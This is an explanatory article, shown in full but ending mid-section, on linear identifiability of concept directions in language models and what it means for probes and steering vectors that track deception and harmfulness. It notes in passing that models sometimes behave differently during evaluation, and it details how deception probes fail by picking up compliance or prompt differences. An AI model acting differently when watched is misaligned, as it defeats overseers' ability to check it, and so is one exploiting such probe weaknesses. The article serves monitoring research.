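# When data diversity makes safety-relevant concepts linearly isolable and steerable

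## Concept directions and the question of uniqueness

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. Researchers have found that some properties of the text, such as its language, its sentiment or the truth of a statement in it, correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. They can measure how far a text lies along such a direction to estimate the property, or push the numbers along it while the model runs, which often changes what the model writes. The properties of most interest in AI safety include deception and harmfulness.

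Monitoring a model's internals is appealing because its text can mislead. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) notes that models sometimes change their behaviour during evaluation, which a monitor that sees only text may miss, and that monitors built on a model's internals can fail when the data change. Some of that trouble, perhaps most of it, depends on whether the direction a researcher has found for deception is unique, or is one of many that fit the evidence equally well but give different results on other data.

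### How text becomes a prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). At every layer and every token it computes a vector, usually with some thousands of entries. That vector is the activation. The prediction of the next token depends directly on just one activation, the one at the last layer and the last token. Call it $h(x)$, where $x$ is the text so far. The model also holds a vector $u(y)$ for each token $y$ that could come next, the unembedding of that token. The dot product of the two vectors (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is the token's score, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

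$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(h(x)\cdot u(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(h(x)\cdot u(y')\big)}$$

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. In the formula, activations and unembeddings affect the probabilities only through their dot products. Adding the same vector to every unembedding shifts all the scores for a given text by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between unembeddings matter.

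### Probes, steering vectors and contrast pairs

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To train one, a researcher collects texts with known labels (such as honest and dishonest answers), records the activation $h$ for each at a chosen layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one label and low for the other. The weight vector $w$ is the probe's reading vector. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order.

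A steering vector goes into the model instead of reading from it. At layer $\ell$ the researcher replaces the activation $h_\ell(x)$ with

$$\tilde h_\ell(x) = h_\ell(x) + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

The vector $v$ often comes from contrast pairs, pairs of texts meant to differ in one concept. With $n$ pairs $(x_i^+, x_i^-)$, the difference of means is

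$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\big).$$

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used 50 pairs for each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Some methods use far fewer. One probe that von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* comes from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The words "meant to" in the definition matter here because a yes and a no differ in more than helpfulness.

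A concept direction is the vector along which activations move when one concept changes and all others stay fixed. It can differ from the concept's reading vector, though the two are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of the same length. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the difference with two concepts, "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on that picture, suppose that cat has the direction $(1, 0)$ and happy has the direction $(1, 1)$. The reading vector that picks out cats and ignores happiness is then $(1, -1)$. It is a perfect probe here, giving 1 for a cat, 1 for a happy cat, whose activation is $(2, 1)$, and 0 for a happy dog at $(1, 1)$. But $(1, -1)$ equals twice the cat direction minus the happy direction, so adding it as a steering vector increases cat and reduces happiness.

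### Three meanings of "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three different meanings of the phrase in the literature.

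The oldest reading of linearity concerns differences. In early word models, the vector from "man" to "woman" was roughly parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen". Applied to activations, this reading requires the step from "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England" to point the same way as every other step from male to female. On another reading, a concept is linear if a linear probe can measure it, so that the log-odds of French output, for instance, are a weighted sum of the activation's entries. On the most demanding reading, which concerns intervention, a concept is linear if adding some vector changes it, for example from English to French, without changing other concepts.

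Park and colleagues proved when a concept's direction can be used to read or steer the concept. They define a concept as a factor that can vary while others stay fixed, as language and gender can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". If all the unembedding differences for a concept share one direction, that direction is a reading vector for the concept. If all the activation differences share a direction, adding it makes the target value more likely without changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently. Both results assume that a shared direction exists, and they describe an ideal reading vector, which a probe fitted to real data may not match. If the French text were mostly about men, for example, a probe for French could also respond to maleness.

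Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that the choice of reading does not matter if activations are a linear function of the underlying concepts, since additive shifts and linear encoding then imply each other. Without that assumption, the readings are no longer equivalent. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe can separate the values of a concept even where no consistent direction exists for changing it. Some concepts do not lie on a line at all. Lee and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

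### Identifiability

Statisticians have a word for the uniqueness at issue here. A quantity is identifiable if the data fix it, apart from a stated set of harmless changes. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give the formal version. Write $\theta$ for everything inside a model and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities it produces. The model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if

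$$p_\theta = p_{\tilde\theta} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \sim \tilde\theta.$$

Two models with the same outputs may then differ only in ways that $\sim$ permits. Rescaling a steering vector is harmless, since halving $\alpha$ offsets doubling $v$, but mixing two concepts is not, so it matters which of these $\sim$ permits.

A toy example shows how mixing can go undetected. Two models have two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of four words. For one text about a queen, model 1 computes the activation $(2, -1)$ and model 2 computes $(1, -1)$.

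| Word | Unembedding in model 1 | Unembedding in model 2 | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Both models give "queen" a probability of about 64% and "reine" about 24%. Their probabilities match for every text, provided that model 2 computes $(a+b, b)$ whenever model 1 computes $(a, b)$. However, the first entry of the activation tracks only gender in model 1 but gender plus French in model 2. The direction for French is $(0, 1)$ in model 1 and $(1, 1)$ in model 2. Adding model 1's French direction, $(0, 1)$, to an activation in model 2 makes French words more likely relative to English ones, as intended, but also makes female words less likely relative to male ones.

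The example does not depend on its particular numbers. Park and colleagues point out that multiplying every activation by any invertible matrix $M$ and every unembedding by the inverse transpose $M^{-\top}$ leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every version. This transformation turns a concept direction $v$ into $Mv$ and a reading vector $w$ into $M^{-\top}w$, which is why *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the two as different kinds of object. The transformation can also change angles. In the example, gender and French are perpendicular in model 1 but at 45 degrees in model 2.

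*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links clean steering to perpendicular concept directions, a common rule of thumb, but cautions that real concept directions are rarely quite perpendicular. The directions in model 2 are far from perpendicular, yet adding $(1,1)$ changes only French. This works because the direction for French is perpendicular to the unembedding difference between "queen" and "king", a condition that Park and colleagues prove in general.

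Linear identifiability, the weaker of two results, means that the data determine the representation up to an invertible matrix, which can still mix concepts. Joshi and colleagues point out that a steering vector recovered only to this degree is a weighted sum of many concepts' directions, so adding it can change every one of those concepts. From here on, a concept is isolable if the data determine its own direction up to scale, with no other concepts mixed in.

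Uniqueness can remain a problem even for a safety team that only needs to understand one model. The concept directions in that model are fixed, whatever other models with the same outputs look like inside, but the team cannot identify them from its outputs or weights alone. It also needs evidence about which changes in activation go with which concepts. This evidence comes from labelled texts and contrast pairs, and it can leave the directions just as uncertain.

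### What a mixed direction does in practice

Suppose that in all of a probe's training data, the true answers are also the ones that follow instructions. A reading vector for truth, one for compliance, and any blend of the two would all fit the data perfectly. Compliance is then a confound, a feature that varies along with the target and can be mistaken for it, and we can't tell from the probe's accuracy on similar data which vector it has learned.

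Von Klinski and colleagues built tests to separate such features and applied them to eight earlier probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They had the model play characters such as a flat-earther and tested whether the probes could still distinguish its true statements from its false ones. One probe, trained on true facts placed after instructions to be honest or dishonest, reached an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. When both kinds of answer were placed under the same character's prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the apparent lie detection therefore seems to have come from detecting differences in the prompt.

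Another probe, trained on the largest dataset of the group (nearly 130,000 responses), scored almost the same after that change (0.901, down from 0.906). But it scored only 0.032 on questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. That is far below chance, so the probe was detecting a strong and stable signal, but the signal seems to have been mostly compliance. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the probe needed examples in which the true answer was not the compliant one.

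The same worry applies to steering. A vector that mixes honesty with obedience could appear to work in tests where the two agree but have a different effect when they conflict, which is when monitoring or correction matters most.

### The argument in five premises

Recent theory offers a route to something better. No one paper sets out the whole argument, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. Varied outputs fix the representation up to a linear map. If two models of the same dimension give the same probabilities, and their activations and unembedding differences vary enough (output diversity), then some invertible matrix turns the activations of one into those of the other. Marconato and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Roeder and colleagues.
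2. Concepts enter the representation linearly. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of hidden concepts and prove that, under their conditions, the final activation is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of those concepts' probabilities given the text.
3. Independent variation in the data separates the concepts. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, recover $n$ concepts from $n+2$ datasets that select for different combinations of them (environment diversity). Joshi and colleagues instead use pairs of texts in which several unknown concepts change at once, so long as no two always change together (shift diversity).
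4. A separated direction steers its own concept and little else.
5. Deception and harmfulness meet all these conditions.

If the premises hold, a researcher with the right data can find the direction for deception and trust it in settings the data did not cover. The first three premises rest on theorems, so the doubt about them is whether real models and datasets satisfy the theorems' conditions. "Diversity" also means something different in each premise. A model trained on a large share of the internet may well have outputs varied enough for the linear-map theorem, while the hundred contrast pairs someone uses to probe it change honesty and tone together in every pair. Lee and colleagues warn that theorems built on the softmax formula cover only the last layer, but much probing and steering takes place in the middle of the network.

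The claim about steering also has theoretical support, from Park and colleagues' theorem, but it faces a different kind of challenge. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the later layers barely respond to many directions in the activation space, so adding one of these directions to a steering vector leaves the output almost unchanged. If so, a vector that steers well need not be the concept direction, and successful steering is weak evidence of having found it.

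The premise about deception and harmfulness looks the weakest. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that deception probes may fire on role-play, villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary when nobody is being deceived. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its harmfulness probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful in an independent set of prompts. Better data might fix both problems, but it would not fix the one that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) raise in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They found that a single general-purpose probe improved only modestly on its baseline, while probes matched to particular types of deception could potentially do considerably better. Deception may be several concepts under one name, in which case there is no single direction for these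 theorems to recover.

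## Uniqueness up to a linear map: what varied outputs determine

In the two toy models with the same outputs, one matrix turned the activations of the first into those of the second. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that models with the same outputs can differ only in this way once their vectors vary enough. Their theorem covers any model that scores its outputs with a dot product and passes the scores through the softmax function. That includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, and most of their successors.

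### Output diversity

Write $d$ for the number of entries in the last-layer activation. Pick any token $y_0$ as a pivot and measure every unembedding from it, so that $u_0(y) = u(y) - u(y_0)$. A model has output diversity if

$$\operatorname{span}\{h(x) : x \text{ any text}\} = \mathbb{R}^d \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{span}\{u_0(y) : y \text{ any token}\} = \mathbb{R}^d.$$

The span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by scaling and adding them. The condition therefore means that no direction is orthogonal to all the activations, or to all the unembedding differences. The choice of pivot does not matter, because $u(y)-u(y') = u_0(y)-u_0(y')$ for every pair of tokens. Marconato and colleagues state the condition in this form, while Roeder and colleagues require $d$ pairs of tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent in both models.

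Output diversity is defined only in terms of the model's own vectors, although its name suggests a property of the training data. Roeder and colleagues point out that, given enough tokens, random initial weights satisfy the unembedding half of the definition with probability one, so a network could satisfy that half before any training. The training text affects output diversity only indirectly, by changing the vectors. A model could have output diversity even if honesty and politeness went together in every document of its training data.

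A model with $d$-dimensional activations needs at least $d+1$ tokens to produce $d$ independent differences. Language models have far more. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 tokens per dimension. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) also lists GPT-3 and Mistral 7B as models with large enough vocabularies.

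### The proof

Suppose two models, $(h,u)$ and $(\tilde h,\tilde u)$, have the same vocabulary and dimension $d$, and give the same probabilities for every text. Suppose also that the first has output diversity.

Start with the log-ratio of any token's probability to the pivot's. The denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot u_0(y).$$

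The probabilities match, so the log-ratios match too, and for every text and token

$$h(x)\cdot u_0(y) = \tilde h(x)\cdot \tilde u_0(y).$$

Output diversity guarantees $d$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_d$ whose differences $u_0(y_i)$ are linearly independent. Put these differences side by side as the columns of a $d\times d$ matrix $L$, and build $\tilde L$ from the same tokens in the other model. The $d$ equations for these tokens become a single one, $L^\top h(x) = \tilde L^\top \tilde h(x)$. Since the columns of $L$ are independent, $L$ has an inverse, and

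$$h(x) = A\,\tilde h(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top}\tilde L^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ does not depend on the text. It must be invertible, because every $h(x)$ lies in its range and the $h(x)$ together span all $d$ dimensions. Substituting $A\tilde h(x)$ for $h(x)$ in the equation for the scores then gives $u_0(y) = A^{-\top}\tilde u_0(y)$ for the unembeddings. Marconato and colleagues slightly improve on the original argument by using the diversity of only one model.

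The recipe works on the king-and-queen example from the previous section. Take "king" as the pivot, with "queen" and "roi" as the two other tokens. Then $L$ is the identity matrix, and

$$A = \tilde L^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns model 2's activation $(1,-1)$ into model 1's $(2,-1)$, as it should. The word "reine" played no part, since three tokens are enough in two dimensions.

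The theorem establishes agreement between models. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call this statistical identifiability. They distinguish it from structural identifiability, which means that the representation matches the factors that produced the data. Two models could agree perfectly up to a linear map even if neither had a direction for deception. Liu and colleagues' theorem addresses the separate question of whether concepts enter the activations linearly.

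### Three tokens in two dimensions

Having $d+1$ tokens is necessary for output diversity but does not guarantee it. Marconato and colleagues give a counterexample with the unembeddings

$$u(y_0) = (1,0), \qquad u(y_1) = (1,1), \qquad u(y_2) = (1,-1).$$

All three vectors have the same first entry, so the differences from $y_0$ are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which span only the second axis. An activation $(a,b)$ gives the scores $a$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so $a$ has no effect on them. The activations $(3,1)$ and $(-5,1)$ both give the three tokens probabilities of about 24%, 67% and 9%.

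A second model can have the same unembeddings and any values in the first entry of its activations. Marconato and colleagues add a small cosine wave to that entry, which turns a straight line of activations into a wavy curve. The two models' outputs are identical, but no matrix maps one set of activations to the other. The first entry could even carry a concept that the other model does not represent. A probe for that concept would then work perfectly on one model and fail on the other, even though their outputs are the same.

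Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by setting aside whatever the outputs do not determine. Let $\mathcal F$ be the span of the activations and $\mathcal G$ the span of the unembedding differences. Projecting $\mathcal G$ onto $\mathcal F$ gives a subspace $\mathcal M$, and projecting $\mathcal F$ onto $\mathcal G$ gives a subspace $\mathcal N$ of the same dimension. The scores relative to the pivot depend only on the part of $h(x)$ in $\mathcal M$ and the part of $u_0(y)$ in $\mathcal N$. They prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when compatible invertible linear maps connect these parts. The rest of each activation can vary in any way, linear or not.

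In this version, the two models can also have activations of different dimensions, but the dimension of $\mathcal M$, which they call the effective complexity, must be the same in both. In the three-token example it is 1, because the outputs fix the second entry up to scale and leave the first entry free. When output diversity holds, $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$ are the whole space, and for models of equal dimension the result reduces to the original theorem.

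### All or none

Which linear properties of one model must then hold in every other model with the same outputs? The main property that Marconato and colleagues study involves a question appended to a text. Let $s$ be the text "All roads lead to Rome" and $q$ the question "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if some matrix $A_q$ and vector $a_q$ satisfy

$$h(s\,q) = A_q\,h(s) + a_q \quad\text{for every text } s,$$

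at least in the components that affect the answer tokens. The activation before the question then already determines the answer in a simple way. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are a linear function of $h(s)$, with reading vector $A_q^\top\big(u(\text{yes})-u(\text{no})\big)$, so a linear probe on the text alone can predict how the model would reply.

They prove that, under output diversity, either all models with the same probabilities have this property for a given question or none do. Without diversity, the result still holds if the property involves only the parts in $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$.

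A safety team would naturally append a question like "Is the speaker lying?" If one model represents the answer linearly, the existence of a probe doesn't depend on the particular training run. But the probe predicts the model's own answer, which may be wrong or dishonest. The theorem also leaves open whether real models fall under "all" or "none". On that question, Marconato and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, who found evidence of this kind of linearity in the hidden layers of language models.

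### What a linear map keeps and what it changes

Parallel vectors stay parallel under a linear map. If the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" is $\beta$ times the step from "easy" to "easiest", it is still $\beta$ times that step after we multiply both by any matrix. Marconato and colleagues show that two unembedding differences are parallel (within $\mathcal N$) exactly when the log-odds between one pair of words are a fixed multiple of the log-odds between the other pair, for every text. Anyone with access to the output probabilities could therefore check for parallelism without looking inside the model.

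Linear separability is also preserved, because a probe's reading vector changes with the activations so that every text keeps the same score. The new difference of means is $A$ times the old one.

Angles and lengths can change far more than they did in the king-and-queen example. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 10\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

leaves $(1,0)$ alone and sends $(0,1)$ to $(10,1)$. Two perpendicular directions end up less than 6 degrees apart, one of them ten times as long as before, again without any change in the probabilities. The cosine similarity between a deception direction and a role-play direction is therefore not something the outputs determine. The same goes for the nearest neighbours of an activation, and for the result of "removing" a concept by projecting activations onto the space perpendicular to its direction.

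I would not conclude that angles in a trained model are meaningless.

Kornblith and colleagues, whose argument Nielsen and colleagues discuss, argue that a measure of similarity should ignore only rotations, reflections and overall scaling, partly because gradient descent behaves the same way under those changes but not under all linear maps. Yao and colleagues conclude more generally that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. If representations related by any invertible linear map count as the same, we can still claim that a probe exists, but claiming that two concepts are perpendicular requires a stricter standard and a reason for choosing it.

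Some indirect evidence suggests that real models are close to satisfying the diversity condition. Researchers often see parallel differences when they plot activations or unembeddings along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues find this surprising, because large variation in the parts of the vectors that outputs do not constrain would dominate the plots and hide the pattern. They suggest that output diversity may hold at the dimensions people choose, or that training favours tidier solutions than the theorem requires.

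### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed a way to choose a geometry on principle. An inner product is a rule for computing angles and lengths, and they call one causal if it makes any two concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that such concepts are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, and arrive at

$$\langle u, u'\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u',$$

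where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with each token counted once. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same idea as a change of coordinates: subtract a constant vector from the unembeddings, then apply one of the matrix changes that leave the outputs alone, chosen so that the ordinary dot product gives the desired angles.

In model 2 of the king-and-queen example, the four unembeddings give

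$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.25 & -0.25\\ -0.25 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}8 & 4\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unembedding differences for gender and French are $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. Their ordinary dot product is $-1$, but their causal inner product is 0, so by that measure they are perpendicular, as they are in model 1. This agreement holds in general, because a matrix that changes the unembeddings also changes $\Sigma$, and the two changes cancel exactly in the causal inner product.

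The inner product also connects reading with steering, which *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes as its purpose. Multiplying the French reading vector $(0,1)$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives $(4,4)$, a multiple of $(1,1)$, which is the French concept direction in that model. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) explains that in a real model, adding a male-to-female direction found this way might change the odds between "king" and "queen" without changing those between "king" and "King".

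However, the result depends on the vocabulary. If "reine" were missing from the example, the angle between gender and French would be 60 degrees instead of 90, even though the remaining vectors would be unchanged. Real vocabularies have many such gaps, and counting each token once gives a rare fragment of code the same weight as "the". *The Information Geometry of Softmax* starts from the geometry of the softmax distributions instead. Output diversity alone gives no reason to prefer either approach.

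### Models that only nearly agree

The theorem assumes that two models give exactly the same probabilities, but separately trained models almost never do. Their probabilities might still differ even with unlimited training data. Marconato and colleagues note that a fixed activation size limits which distributions a model can express, and that softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, although some sequences never occur in real text.

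Roeder and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and recorded activations at the last layer and three earlier ones. They compared the models in pairs using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate best. An average correlation of 1 means a linear map turns one set into the other, and 0 means no linear relation. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't quite test it, because the four models differ in activation size and the original theorem requires equal sizes.

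A natural hope is that nearly equal probabilities imply nearly linear relations between activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that this fails for the most common measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p') = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}.$$

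It is zero when the two models agree completely. It weights each disagreement by the token's probability, so large disagreements about very unlikely tokens add almost nothing to it.

Their construction exploits that weighting. In the first model, all the unembeddings have the same length $\rho$, and each text's activation is closest in angle to the unembedding of its most likely token. The second model assigns the same unembedding vectors to different tokens and moves each activation so that it keeps its angle to the unembedding of its most likely token. As $\rho$ grows, both models put almost all the probability on the same token, so the divergence shrinks. But the other tokens' unembeddings are arranged differently around that token's, and no linear map can undo the rearrangement. In their simulation, the divergence fell from 0.8866 at $\rho=3$ to 0.0001 at $\rho=18$, while the mean canonical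 correlation never rose above 0.001.

Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showed something similar. In one model the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in a retrained copy they lay between the cars and the horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they performed similarly but did not have the near-identical outputs described in the theorem. In a separate simulated task, wider networks had more similar representations, which offers some hope for large models.

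The problem could well affect language models, because often only a few next tokens are plausible. Two models may both predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" but arrange the other hundred thousand tokens quite differently.

The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues offers a remedy, which is to compare the scores themselves (also called logits). Let $z(x)$ be the list of a model's scores for all tokens, shifted so that they average zero. The logit distance is defined by

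$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \,\lVert z(x) - z'(x)\rVert^2,$$

which gives an unlikely token as much weight as a likely one. They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations is at least

$$1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{d\,\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's scores along the weakest of the $d$ directions in which they vary. Output diversity becomes a matter of degree here. A model may technically span the whole space, but if one direction hardly affects the scores, $\mu$ is tiny and the guarantee is empty. A related bound covers probes: if a linear probe recovers a concept's probabilities from one model, some linear probe on the other recovers them with an error that shrinks with the logit distance.

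A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some $\tau$. In that case

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This bound is little help in practice. If the least likely token has a probability of one in ten billion, the bound multiplies the divergence by about 21 trillion, so even a divergence of 0.0001 allows a squared logit distance of about two billion.

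Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. One of their datasets, SUB, has synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, labelled with 33 attributes such as crest colour. A linear probe on the teacher's activations identified the attribute 92% of the time. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than the teacher (93% against 91%), but probes on their activations identified the attribute only 6% of the time, where guessing gives 3%. Probes on students trained on logits identified it 72% or 75% of the time, depending on the loss, and those students classified 92% of the birds correctly.

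The gap is large, but it comes from image models with ten-dimensional representations, and the paper leaves language models to future work. It also notes that if the teacher's scores for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, a student trained to match logits copies that noise. Other researchers have found linear similarity between models trained with cross-entropy loss, even though that loss has the same weakness as KL divergence. Something other than the loss, perhaps the early phase of training, may explain this similarity.

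*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) also assumes close logits. It proves that, under some smoothness conditions, each input token must then influence the predictions of two language models by nearly the same amount. This result does not determine the activations between input and output.

### Why the middle layers are harder

All the results so far about activations, exact or approximate, cover only the last layer, which is the limit Lee and colleagues warn of. Probes and steering vectors usually work on middle layers, where *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) shows that at least the linear ambiguity remains. If a layer's output $Z$ enters the next layer through a weight matrix $W$, then replacing $Z$ with $QZ$ and $W$ with $WQ^{-1}$, for any invertible $Q$, changes nothing downstream.

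The last-layer proof worked because it ruled out every difference except a linear one. That step doesn't extend to the middle of a network, because later layers are nonlinear and could in principle undo a nonlinear distortion. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that even in networks that only multiply by one matrix after another, hidden representations can drift continuously while the output stays fixed. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues still described the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

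Nelson and colleagues have since made progress on it. They prove that if the data fix a network's outputs, they also nearly fix its intermediate activations, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. This is stronger than uniqueness up to a linear map, because those changes preserve angles and lengths. The price is a condition on the later layers, which must not stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of $1+L$. The remaining error is at most

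$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. Because of the square root, the error grows quickly at first: a distortion of 1% ($L=0.01$) already gives a factor of 0.14, and a doubling of distances ($L=1$) gives 1.73.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test but note that several common training techniques push networks towards it. Language models may not meet it. If Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that the later layers barely respond to many directions in the activation space, those layers shrink some distances almost to nothing, which makes $L$ very large and the bound useless. A probe at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B would have this guarantee only if layers 17 to 32 roughly preserved small distances.

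## How concepts in text become directions in a model

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the last-layer activations of a well-trained model are approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of hidden concepts given the text.

### Concepts as hidden causes

Liu and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as the tense of a sentence or its topic. Write $c$ for a full combination of values, one for each concept. The concepts may influence each other in any way, and together they generate both the text so far, $x$, and the next token, $y$:

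$$p(x,y) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c).$$

This formula makes the strong assumption that once all the concepts are known, the text adds no information about the next token. Anything in the text that affects the next token must therefore count as a concept, even an open bracket. The number of possible combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so 27 of them give about 134 million combinations.

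The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For any combination $c$ that could produce the token,

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \log p(c\mid x) + \log p(y\mid c) - \log p(c\mid x,y).$$

The left side does not depend on $c$, so the equation survives averaging over $c$ with any weights. Liu and colleagues use the weights $p(c\mid y)$, then subtract the same equation for a pivot token $y_0$. On the left this gives the difference between the two tokens' scores:

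$$h(x)\cdot u_0(y) = \sum_c \big[p(c\mid y)-p(c\mid y_0)\big]\log p(c\mid x) + k(y) - r(x,y).$$

Here $k(y)$ depends only on the token, and the remainder $r(x,y)$ collects the averages of $\log p(c\mid x,y)$ and $\log p(c\mid x,y_0)$. With output diversity, $d$ such equations determine $h(x)$, as in the proof of linear identifiability. If the remainder is negligible,

$$h(x) \approx B\,\lambda(x) + b,$$

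where $\lambda(x)$ lists $\log p(c\mid x)$ for every combination, and $B$ and $b$ are the same for all texts.

### What the conditions require

Every condition except output diversity helps keep the remainder small. Near-invertibility means that a reader could infer the concepts from the text $x$ and next token $y$ with near certainty. If $c^*$ is the most probable combination of concepts, then $\epsilon = 1-p(c^*\mid x,y)$ must be close to 0.

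The condition of slowly changing posteriors limits how much one token can reveal by itself. The total variation distance (TV) between $p(c\mid y)$ and $p(c\mid y_0)$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, must be much smaller than $1/|\log\epsilon|$. Finally, coverage requires that swapping $y$ for $y_0$ after the same text changes no combination's log-probability by more than some $\delta$, which must also be close to 0. Together these give roughly

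$$|r(x,y)| \lesssim 2\,\mathrm{TV}\,|\log\epsilon| + \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a TV of 0.2, the first term alone is about 1.8, enough to change the odds between two tokens by a factor of six.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. "King" and "queen" indicate opposite genders, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1 and the condition fails. But linearity is easiest to prove in a case that the conditions exclude, where every token reveals the whole combination of concepts. The remainder is then exactly zero, and the difference in scores is the log-odds of the two combinations plus a constant.

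The bound also doesn't establish that the remainder is small relative to the concept term, which is what matters. The weights on the concepts' log-probabilities are the differences $p(c\mid y)-p(c\mid y_0)$, whose absolute values add up to twice the TV, so lowering the TV shrinks the concept term along with the remainder.

### One concept, one direction

To get from combinations to single concepts, Liu and colleagues assume that the text alone nearly determines every concept. The log-probability of a combination then splits approximately into a part for one concept and a part for the rest. The proof supports this split only loosely. It shows that the KL divergence between the two sides of this approximation vanishes, but KL divergence gives little weight to improbable combinations, whose log-probabilities are among the largest entries in $\lambda(x)$ by magnitude.

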